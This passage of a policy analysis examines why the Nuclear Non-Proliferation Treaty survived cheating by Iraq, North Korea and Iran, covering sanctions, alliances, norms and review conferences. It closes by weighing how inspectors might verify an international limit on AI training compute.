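The reward and penalty together must therefore be worth at least as much as the advantage of arming. A state could also accept the reward and then cheat. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability *q*, and it then loses the reward *a* and suffers a further penalty *s*. A state whose rival complies will also comply only if *q*(*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *c*, where *z* − *c* is the advantage of arming. If inspectors catch only half of all cheaters, the reward and further penalty together must be worth at least twice that advantage.

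A simple example, setting penalties aside at first, shows why a mixture takes fewer resources. Suppose 100 states would join for a reward worth 3, while ten others need 6. Offering everyone 6 would require rewards worth 660 in total. A treaty worth 3 to each member, with private deals worth another 3 to each of the ten, would require 360. If one more state demanded 60, leaving it out and punishing it might take fewer resources than meeting its demand.

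Verdier sorts real states into three groups. Mexico, Peru and Senegal had little reason to want a bomb and joined quickly on the treaty's own terms. South Korea and Taiwan needed extra promises or threats to join. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. He also reports that states' decisions to join were statistically related to how burdensome compliance was for them and to the separate incentives they received.

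The model treats the nuclear powers as a single player, so it leaves out why they act together, which Coe and Vaynman try to explain. If the nuclear powers compete for friends, a reluctant state can ask each of them for a better offer and has less to fear from any one.

### Sanctions that the United States never had to impose

Sanctions have a poor record where governments have imposed them. They did not stop North Korea, and Iran accepted limits only after years of pressure. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that this record is misleading because it leaves out the states that never started a programme.

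In the late 1970s, American laws made the threat of sanctions credible by committing the United States to impose them on states that took certain steps towards a bomb. A government that depended on American trade, aid or troops could work out in advance what it would lose and, if it was rational, would not start a weapons programme. Only governments with little to lose would go ahead, and sanctions would usually fail to stop them.

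In a hypothetical example, twenty governments would each gain 4 points from having a bomb. Under American sanctions, sixteen of them would lose 6 points and the other four would lose only 1. The sixteen never start a weapons program. The four do, and none of them stops when the United States sanctions them. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will find that they failed all four times, although the threat of sanctions deterred sixteen of the twenty governments.

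Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, using a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. The results support his claim that sanctions have deterred new programmes since the late 1970s but have not halted existing ones. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, a profile written when he finished his doctorate, nearly a dozen countries started programmes to develop a bomb between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had done so since.

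Other changes could explain part of this fall. The main exporting countries began to coordinate their nuclear sales in the mid-1970s, and Julia Macdonald points out in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues that the effects of sanctions are difficult to separate from those of such changes. Miller's finding that dependence on the United States mattered helps separate the two, because export controls should also have restrained states that were not dependent. But many dependent states were also under American protection, which gave them less need for a bomb.

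Sanctions also deter a government only if it expects to avoid them by behaving well. Miller (2019) recommends giving a state prompt and meaningful relief once it agrees to a bargain, even if this sometimes means lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons. The United States did the opposite when it restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Jang (2022) explains in *Dealing with Allies' Nuclear Ambitions* that South Korea and Taiwan had hostile neighbours in the 1970s and feared that the United States would abandon them. Both explored nuclear weapons despite American security guarantees.

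South Korea signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until April 1975, after the United States threatened to cancel economic and nuclear contracts. It also planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The NPT allows such plants under safeguards, but this one would have brought South Korea much closer to a bomb.

According to Verdier, the United States threatened to stop delivering fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction in South Korea. It also promised to keep its military forces in the country. The French sale did not go ahead.

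In 1973, Taiwan assured the United States that it would not acquire a plutonium plant, according to an American embassy cable that Miller cites. In 1976, the IAEA found discrepancies in Taiwan's plutonium declarations, and Taiwan was again seeking plutonium technology. The American ambassador threatened to end nuclear, military and economic assistance. Gibbons and Herzog report that Taiwan then stopped the disputed work.

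They stress that the Soviet Union did not interfere or offer either government an alternative. This is weaker evidence of collusion than it may seem, because both governments were strongly anti-communist and could hardly have asked the Soviet Union for help. France was a more realistic alternative for South Korea, and the United States had to block the French sale.

The United States did not have to carry out its threats, so the punisher's loss in the earlier condition for punishing was close to zero. An enforcer in this position can act without losing much, even if other members do nothing.

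Pressure did not end South Korea's interest altogether, since its scientists secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* compares South Korea with Iran, Brazil and Pakistan in the same decade and finds that pressure had a mixed record. The United States did not consistently put non-proliferation first, and a country's basic circumstances tended to influence its decision more than American diplomacy did. South Korea relied on American troops for its defence, which gave the United States leverage that it never had over Pakistan.

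### Weak targets and tolerated outsiders

All the states in the table were much weaker than the United States, and several depended on it. Their cases are therefore little guide to what would happen if a rich, well-connected member cheated. Nobody has punished the five nuclear-weapon states for failing to disarm under Article VI.

South Korea may one day be a harder test. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998, but that regional threats have led to active discussion of the question. South Korea trades far more than it did in 1975, so sanctions would hurt it badly. But the United States would also lose an important trading partner and damage an alliance it needs against North Korea and China. South Koreans might reasonably doubt that the United States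 would keep sanctions in place for long.

The United States was also more lenient towards friendly states outside the NPT. It tried to keep Israel, Pakistan and South Africa (which joined only in 1991) from developing nuclear weapons. When this failed, it asked them not to test or announce their weapons. Rabinowitz and Miller see these bargains as part of non-proliferation policy, because an open test might have led other states to follow.

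Nuti thinks the United States made them because it had more urgent aims in the Cold War. The case of Pakistan supports his view. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

India openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions. Within a decade, President George W. Bush's government had concluded an agreement with India that opened the way for civilian nuclear trade.

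Israel, India and Pakistan had never promised to stay non-nuclear, so tolerating them did not mean excusing a breach of the NPT. Tolerating them did make membership look less valuable. In Verdier's model, the threat of exclusion helps persuade states to join, but India was able to keep its bombs and still buy foreign reactors and uranium. A state already in the NPT could not easily follow India's example, because it would first have to leave the treaty and then survive years of pressure like those India faced.

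### When the enforcers disagree

Coe and Vaynman tested a theory designed for two superpowers. Macdonald asked in 2017 whether the United States could keep paying for enforcement alone, and whether China would want to collude with it as the Soviet Union had.

Gibbons and Herzog are pessimistic, arguing that the NPT did well when two superpowers agreed on it, and later when the United States dominated. Now that Russia and China are stronger, more governments have to agree, and those governments' interests overlap less. A state under American pressure can turn to Russia or China for trade, aid or reactors. Both countries have agreed to supply nuclear technology to states without an Additional Protocol, and Russia is financing power plants in two of them, Egypt and Belarus. When the United States tried in 2010 to make leaving the NPT harder, neither Russia nor China championed the idea, and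 the effort failed.

American financial sanctions may also lose force. They are powerful because so much of the world's business depends on dollars and American banks. Gibbons and Herzog expect the sanctions to weaken as other economies grow and more states find ways to trade without dollars.

Events since 2022 have largely confirmed Gibbons and Herzog's warning about the Security Council. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel on North Korea in 2024, and both Russia and China voted against referring Iran in September 2026. But Gibbons and Herzog also think it unlikely that either country wants more nuclear-armed states, and neither is known to be helping a new state build a bomb. So far, Russia and China have broken the superpowers' old understanding only by sheltering states that the United States wants to punish.

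Sheltering still makes enforcement harder. In the invented example, a superpower that loses 0.1 for each state it coerces could coerce up to nineteen before it would do as well by letting everybody arm. If the rival's help to the targets raised that loss to 0.4, the superpower could coerce only four. The United States and its allies have also relied increasingly on methods that Russia and China cannot veto. They restored the UN sanctions on Iran through snapback, and the United States and Israel bombed its plants, which is a much more dangerous way to enforce a treaty than a joint embargo.

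*Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026) argues that the three powers could still repair their cooperation. It is a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours diplomacy and military restraint. Petrovics writes that Russia's cooperation began to falter after the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

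The January 2026 brief recommends that the United States accept Russia's offer of a one-year extension to New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It also calls for better use of emergency hotlines and for talks with Russia and China on capping certain weapons at equal numbers. Its main argument is that Russia and China have their own interest in preserving the non-proliferation system, because its failure could leave them surrounded by American allies with their own bombs.

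This danger is real, but it did not stop Russia from buying North Korean shells. The main recommendations would restrain the three powers' own arsenals and might build some trust, but they would not commit Russia or China to punishing anyone. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) also favours cooperation but calls its near-term prospects "dim". Russia and China would probably find it easier to agree not to supply enrichment technology than to enforce sanctions on states whose oil or weapons they buy.

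## Why the other parties stayed

Most NPT members never faced US coercion, yet they stayed in the treaty while Iraq, North Korea and Iran broke its rules. Researchers have offered four main explanations: most members never wanted a bomb, those in most danger had a powerful ally, governments came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, and crises led to better rules. All four could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about what would make members leave.

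### Members that never wanted a bomb

Most of the treaty's members could not have built the nuclear weapons they agreed to forgo. Most had no nuclear industry, and many had no enemy that a bomb would deter. *NPT as an antifragile system* (Smetana and O'Mahoney, 2021) cites a count of 31 states that have had the capability to build nuclear weapons, of which ten did so. Even so, many people in the 1960s expected the weapons to spread widely, and NTI credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

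The treaty's good record may partly reflect which states joined it. Suppose 80 out of 100 states have no interest in a bomb, and each of the other 20 has a 10 per cent chance of working on one in any year. All 80 uninterested states join a treaty, along with five of the interested ones, and the treaty restrains nobody. On average, about 0.6 per cent of members will be working on a bomb in a given year, compared with 10 per cent of outsiders. Anyone who compared only these two rates would conclude that the treaty had cut the risk by more than nine-tenths.

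CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes other members that the treaty does restrain. Some want a bomb but join because of pressure from allies or the prospect of nuclear trade. Inspections and the threat of sanctions then hold them back. In others, a new government regrets its predecessor's promise not to build a bomb but stays in the treaty because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. Outsiders can't reliably identify these states, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to behave like one that doesn't.

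The main attempt to separate restraint from selection is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, a 2016 article by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They used countries' characteristics to estimate how likely each was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then matched members with non-members that had a similar estimated chance and were alike in other measured ways. In the invented example, they would compare the five interested members with the 15 interested outsiders, and the treaty's apparent effect would vanish.

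The effect remained in Fuhrmann and Lupu's data. According to CSIS, they estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

Matching can only control for what researchers can measure, and governments hide their interest in a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this limit, but their checks suggest that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Few states have built a bomb, and the dates of secret programmes are uncertain, so reclassifying a few cases can also change the findings. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS suspects that statistics may never settle the question, because nobody can assign states to the treaty at random.

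The estimate is still good evidence that the treaty restrained some of its members. But it does not explain why one member's breach failed to spread, which depends more on the majority that had no interest in nuclear weapons. Any unravelling would have to start among the states the treaty was holding back, especially the cheater's neighbours.

### Neighbours with a powerful ally

Neither South Korea nor Japan has built a bomb in the twenty years since North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. The "nuclear domino" theory predicts that when one state gets a bomb, its rivals will build their own, and then their rivals will too. Conditions in 2006 seemed to favor this. South Korea and Japan were rich and within range of North Korean missiles, and Japan already enriched uranium and held tonnes of separated plutonium under safeguards.

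Earlier cases also give the theory only limited support. A dissertation presented at Harvard's Belfer Center found that states were much more likely to explore nuclear weapons when a rival acquired them, but in most cases no more likely to start a weapons programme. Miller thinks scholars have gone too far in dismissing the theory. He argues that several states reacted to China's first test in 1964, and that all but India ended up without a bomb largely because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop them.

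The United States has promised to defend South Korea and Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Many threatened states have no such guarantee. Soon after North Korea's 2006 test, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice went to Tokyo to repeat the promise. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) cite research by Bleek and Lorber supporting the idea that such guarantees reduce a state's incentive to build its own nuclear weapons.

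In the earlier example from Carnegie and Carson's model, the neighbour of a known cheater would arm because a bomb was worth 7 to it and complying only 5. If an ally's protection cuts the bomb's added security from 4 to 1, the bomb's total value falls from 7 to 4 and the neighbour complies.

The guarantee works only if the protected state believes it. In April 2023, the American and South Korean presidents issued the Washington Declaration, which set up a joint group to consult on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026) reports the results of regular polls by the East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, on whether the country should have nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat persists.

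| Year | Support for South Korean nuclear weapons | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69.6% | North Korea launched a series of ballistic missiles |
| 2023 | 58.5% | The United States and South Korea issued the Washington Declaration |
| 2024 | 71.4% | North Korea and Russia grew closer |
| 2025 | 67.5% | – |
| 2026 | 69.1% | – |

If the declaration caused the drop in 2023, its effect lasted about a year. Other polls suggest that many South Koreans do not see American protection as a replacement for a bomb of their own. In the Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026), a record 80 per cent wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, even though confidence in the American nuclear guarantee had risen by 10 percentage points to 59 per cent. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports a Gallup Korea poll in which 58 per cent of those who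 did not think North Korea might start a war still wanted a South Korean bomb.

People may say yes to such questions partly because they do not have to consider the consequences. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, 60 per cent supported nuclear armament, but only 36–37 per cent would still support it if it led to sanctions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. Experts and officials are less keen than the public. *Breaking Bad*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds that only a minority of South Korea's "strategic elites" want nuclear weapons. But 51 per cent of those opposed would change their minds if the United States abandoned South Korea, for example by withdrawing its troops.

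South Korea's government has not followed the polls that favor acquiring nuclear weapons. *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, notes that South Korean authorities have repeatedly ruled out nuclear weapons because of the threat of sanctions. President Lee Jae-myung still wants to rid the whole Korean peninsula of them.

The United States is both South Korea's protector and the state most able to punish it, so it is hard to tell whether protection or the threat of punishment matters more. Either way, the restraint of North Korea's neighbours is weak evidence of what a frightened state would do without such an ally.

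### Did governments come to believe in the rule?

A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave. In *Nonproliferation Norms*, Rublee studied decisions about nuclear weapons in Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany, and described three ways other people's views might have influenced leaders. Leaders may be persuaded, so that they stop wanting a bomb. They may conform, giving up the bomb to win approval or avoid disgrace even though they still want it. Or they may identify with another country and follow its example.

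Norms are difficult to distinguish from self-interest in practice, because a government that fears sanctions will also talk about its principles. The difference would show when circumstances changed. A persuaded government would stay non-nuclear even if its ally left and nobody threatened sanctions. A conforming government would reconsider if respected states began to build bombs without losing their reputations. A purely self-interested government would respond to changes in the penalties or the military danger, but not to other states' opinions.

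By this test, the South Korean polls weigh against persuasion. Well over a third of those who supported building a bomb changed their minds when the interviewer mentioned sanctions, which looks more like self-interest or conformity than persuasion. Libya joined the NPT to buy a reactor and then cheated, so its membership before 2003 is poor evidence of any norm.

Japan ratified the treaty in 1976 after the United States had led it to believe that its supply of nuclear fuel depended on doing so, according to Smetana and O'Mahoney. The Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, a review of a book by Gibbons, describes how the United States used a range of tools to bring Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba into the treaty. Rublee and Gibbons give rival accounts of Japan and Egypt, but both could be right, because pressure may explain why a government joined, and habit or conviction may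 explain why its successors never seriously tried to leave.

Recent withdrawals from other treaties offer a better test. In 2025, Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, and Lithuania also left the one on cluster munitions. *How Resilient is the Non-proliferation Norm?* (Hultman and Norris, 2026) reports that these governments mainly cited the security situation. All five border Russia, and they apparently decided that the weapons would help defend them.

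Both of these treaties depend heavily on norms, since neither has a standing body of inspectors like the IAEA's. The departures show that governments can abandon a norm when they feel threatened. However, departures have been rare, and no state has formally left the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons. The norm against nuclear weapons may also be stronger, because an atomic bomb is far more destructive than a landmine. That norm probably makes restraint easier for many governments, but there is little evidence that it alone would restrain a frightened government.

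### Repairs after a crisis

Smetana and O'Mahoney argue that some breaches have made the non-proliferation system stronger. They call it "antifragile", a term the writer Nassim Taleb coined for things that improve under stress, as muscles do. When a state breaks a norm, the others may condemn it together, clarify what the norm means, distinguish more sharply between members and outsiders, and create new rules. The system has adapted well if it gains members or better means of pursuing its original goals, and badly if its goals become weaker or it loses members.

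The first example is India, which exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. India was not a party to the NPT and so did not violate it, although the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had helped it build. The head of France's atomic energy commission sent congratulations, which he later withdrew, and Henry Kissinger told the US State Department not to issue a strong statement. Canada, however, cut off all nuclear assistance and did not resume it until 2010.

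The exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules. France and West Germany stopped exporting plants for separating plutonium. From December 1976, Canada sold nuclear goods to non-nuclear states only if they belonged to the NPT or accepted safeguards on their whole programme. Joining the treaty, which had mostly placed extra restrictions on a state, now also brought better access to nuclear trade. The export limits also left fewer states able to respond quickly if another state tested a bomb.

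The second example is Iraq, whose secret programme led to the Additional Protocol and stricter export rules. But the IAEA took six years to adopt the protocol, and no other member left in the meantime. This suggests that members had reasons for staying that did not depend on these reforms.

India and Iraq may also be unusually favourable cases for Smetana and O'Mahoney's theory. They acknowledge that both were easy to condemn, and that a breach by one of the five nuclear-weapon states could do much more harm. They add that a system needs time to recover between shocks, and that a breach nobody condemns may encourage others. North Korea fits the theory less well, because the members have never agreed on a rule that would stop another state from leaving in the same way. Smetana and O'Mahoney reply that the system is still adapting to North Korea and Iran, though slowly.

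Other scholars doubt that the NPT can keep adapting. Knopf writes that recent progress in strengthening the system seems to have halted. In *Durable institution under fire?*, Gibbons and Herzog warn that rivalry among the great powers could obstruct both new rules and enforcement. Rublee and Carmen Wunderlich, however, think that disputes over norms can be healthy and that it is too early to declare the NPT dead.

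### The decision to make the treaty permanent

In 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years were up, its members could decide by majority vote to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A member with doubts could have argued for a short extension without withdrawing or raising suspicion that it wanted a bomb.

In May 1995, the treaty's members extended it indefinitely without a vote, even though inspectors had exposed Iraq's programme four years earlier and North Korea had given its first notice of withdrawal in March 1993. If breaches made members lose faith in the treaty, many should have wanted an end date. In return for their support, the non-nuclear members obtained more thorough review conferences, a set of principles on disarmament, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

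The members' decision to extend the treaty is some of the best evidence against unravelling, but it has limits. The United States had lobbied hard for the extension. North Korea had suspended its withdrawal, had agreed about seven months earlier to freeze its plutonium production, and had not yet tested a bomb. So the members were judging a treaty that appeared to have contained both of its known cheaters.

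The extension also took away the non-nuclear members' best means of pressing the five nuclear-armed members to disarm, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. Since then, they have had to rely mainly on the review conferences.

### Three conferences without an agreement

Review conferences have often struggled to reach the consensus that a final document needs. The first, in 1975, succeeded only because delegations could attach their own reservations and interpretations, as UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* explains. The last conference to succeed was in 2010.

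In 2015, the United States blocked the document over a plan for a conference on the Middle Eastern zone. In 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. The 2026 conference began two months after the start of the second war with Iran. Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States insisted the document say Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and also objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

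The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to a decision, so neither country had to block it publicly. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), he then sought agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

The immediate dispute was over naming Iran, but that was probably not the only obstacle. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks that blaming that dispute hides the weakness of the draft itself. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) lists passages that the president had removed or weakened to get closer to agreement, such as one on American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries. Elbahtimy writes that by the end, even many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the draft passed.

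When a review conference fails to agree on a final document, members' obligations do not change, because the treaty, the safeguards agreements and the export rules all stay in force. Such failures are a poor predictor of departures. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed, yet the treaty gained many members during the 1990s. North Korea, the only state to announce that it had left, did so less than three years after the successful conference of 2000.

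Elbahtimy warns against taking too much comfort from this. He argues that a treaty's authority depends on its members' continued investment in it, and he sees the unprecedented three failures in a row as a sign of deepening divisions. Attendance in 2026 supports him, as the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* reports that many delegations were smaller and less senior and that only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. Members who lose interest may remain in the treaty but do little to defend it, for instance when the IAEA's Board votes on a breach.

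### Discontent over disarmament

Many non-nuclear members are angrier with the five nuclear-weapon states than with Iran or North Korea. Kimball writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament obligations. Since February 2026, the United States and Russia have had no agreed limits on their arsenals, for the first time since 1972. At the review conference, the five worked together to remove a commitment to begin disarmament negotiations.

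This looks like the reciprocity problem from game theory, since one group believes the other has not kept its side of the bargain. But the discontented members have not responded by seeking bombs. Many have protested by joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021 and bans the weapons for everyone, so they have repeated their own promise not to acquire them. The new treaty has gained little support among American allies. Four NATO members sent observers to its meeting in 2022, but none did in March 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

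Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, tested whether the two groups were moving further apart. They analysed governments' statements at review conferences with a method called Wordfish, which places speakers on a scale according to how often they use each word. The expected number of times that a word appears in a speech is

exp(α + ψ + βω),

where α allows for the length of the speech, ψ for how common the word is in general, and β for how strongly it distinguishes the two ends of the scale. The speaker's position is ω. Suppose that β is 0.5 for the word "disarmament". In speeches of equal length, a government at position 1 would use it about 2.7 times as often as a government at −1. The method works backwards from the word counts to estimate the positions.

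Barnum and Lo used a scale from concern with non-proliferation to concern with disarmament and found little evidence that the nuclear and non-nuclear states were growing further apart. This weakens the claim that discontent was steadily breaking up the treaty. But two groups can disagree strongly for decades without growing further apart, and governments may not say in public that they are considering a bomb. The article also predates the conferences of 2022 and 2026.

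### Governments keeping their options open

Hedging means moving closer to nuclear weapons, or to another country's nuclear protection, without deciding to build a bomb. European countries are hedging because they fear Russia and have doubts about the United States. Hultman and Norris list several examples from early 2026. Germany's chancellor discussed nuclear protection with France, and Sweden held talks with France and Britain. Finland planned to lift its ban on hosting nuclear weapons. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, went furthest by suggesting that his country might consider its own nuclear weapons.

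Only a Polish bomb would clearly violate the NPT. Seeking a new protector could even help the treaty by giving these states an alternative to building their own weapons. However, some non-nuclear members think that stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory already goes against the treaty, and expanding the practice would add to their discontent.

In May 2026, South Korea announced a plan for at least three nuclear-powered submarines, with the first entering service in the late 2030s. Sputnik reports that they will run on low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. The NPT permits such submarines, but a country that built an enrichment plant to fuel them would also be closer to making bomb material. Americans seem to accept the submarines more readily than a South Korean bomb. The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026) reports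 that 58 per cent support the submarines and 71 per cent oppose a bomb.

Saudi Arabia is the only government that has openly said its decision to forgo nuclear weapons depends on whether a cheater gets them. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible, and he repeated the threat in 2023. In September 2025, Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. The agreement might substitute for a Saudi bomb, but Pakistan has not clearly promised to use its nuclear weapons to defend Saudi Arabia.

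CGSR (2025), a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, records that some experts at a 2025 workshop thought the NPT had proved durable enough to survive its present difficulties, while others saw advanced erosion. So far, the European and South Korean hedging has come more from doubts about American protection than from anger at cheating. An Iranian bomb would be a harder test than North Korea's, because Saudi Arabia has long lacked the kind of defence treaty that South Korea and Japan have with the United States.

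## Detecting a cheater on AI limits, and the damage one could do

The NPT's other members could usually tell who had cheated, they had years to respond, and they could tolerate one more nuclear-armed state. Members of an agreement to limit AI might have none of these advantages.

Governments have not agreed to stop training AI systems beyond a certain level, but researchers have drafted several such agreements and often compare them with the NPT. Training means building a system from data, and for the most capable systems it takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them agree that AI would be hard to inspect and that governments should not simply copy the IAEA, but they disagree about whether AI inspections could ever be as reliable as nuclear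 ones.

### What inspectors could count

Most of the draft agreements would control compute, meaning chips and the processing done on them, because inspectors can find and count chips. The usual limit is a maximum number of arithmetic operations for training one system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in four proposals, which vary by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. By comparison, the IAEA and the US Department of Energy differ by a factor of two on what counts as a significant amount of plutonium.

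New chips are easier to control than uranium. Iraq extracted uranium from its own phosphate ore, and Iran built enrichment plants in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can now build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, because it would be too large and complex. A single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and another, TSMC, produces almost all the most advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre that uses it.

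The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its survey of the largest data centres located only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further work, enough for a hundred hidden data centres with 10,000 chips each. Members of an agreement would have to declare their chips, which would help, but inspectors in Iraq also began with a declaration and missed whatever it left out.

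Uranium is radioactive and leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth. A chip looks much like any other computer part, so searchers would have to look for a working data centre's electricity use and cooling equipment. These signs are fainter at smaller sites. The table gives each site's size in H100s, a widely used chip made by Nvidia. The training times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

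| Chips | Power | Signs visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
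| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ would mainly have to find very large sites, but a state could break a limit of 10²⁴ in a month at a site that looked like a hospital from above.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites with at least 10,000 chips. They base this on one study, in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a state deliberately hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

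The amount of compute needed to train an equally capable system also shrinks over time as developers find better methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the requirement falls to about a third every year. At that rate, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites. Nuclear inspectors have no comparable problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall this quickly. An AI agreement could also restrict the large experiments that lead to better training methods, but this would put much more research under international control.

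### What inspectors could check today

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Under a 1987 missile treaty, for example, they used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. The paper finds no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to an agreement that bans "dangerous" AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training, because inspectors would only need to know how much processing took place.

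Even that is hard to establish afterwards. The isotopes in North Korea's plutonium helped to show how long the fuel had been in the reactor, but a chip keeps no lasting record of its work unless somebody builds one in. Inspectors could instead audit the training. The developer would save copies of the unfinished system at intervals, and inspectors would repeat a few stretches of the training on computers that both sides trusted and check that they got the same results. They would also add up the working hours of all the chips to see whether the declared work accounted for them.

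Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the declared work leaves 5 per cent of their time unexplained. That is equivalent to 500 chips running continuously. At the speed assumed in the table, those 500 chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about two months but would need more than 150 years to reach 10²⁷. How much error inspectors can accept therefore depends heavily on the limit.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They believe that each of the six could eventually detect large violations without the others. However, a state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had improved them. (Their paper, published by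 the research organisation RAND, had not been formally peer reviewed.)

| Method | When it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Now | Reveals little about what the chips are doing |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Now | Depends on people talking or making mistakes |
| Attaching secure monitors to existing chips | 1–3 years | Inspectors must first find the chips |
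| Building secure monitors into new chips | 2–5 years, or 5½–8 years | Older chips stay in use for years |

The estimates for monitoring devices come from Scher and Thiergart, except for the longer one for new chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. If training requirements kept falling to a third each year, inspectors would have to watch for about 400 times less compute after five and a half years and more than 6,000 times less after eight. Ansari assessed 20 hardware-based methods and found that those a treaty needed most were generally the least developed, with physical inspection the main exception.

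Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic because they think wider access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. They are probably right, but the access would have to go well beyond ordinary NPT safeguards. An inspector who reads a company's code may learn how to reproduce its most valuable product, which is less of a risk when inspecting an enrichment plant. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live at the site for a time, with limits on their communication with their own country. Few governments would readily host inspectors with that much access or send their own under those restrictions.

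### Blaming the right state

In the main NPT cases, the cheater hid the plant or material on its own territory. But an AI company based in one country could rent chips in a second to train a system for a customer in a third, so finding out who owned the chips would not show who had used them.

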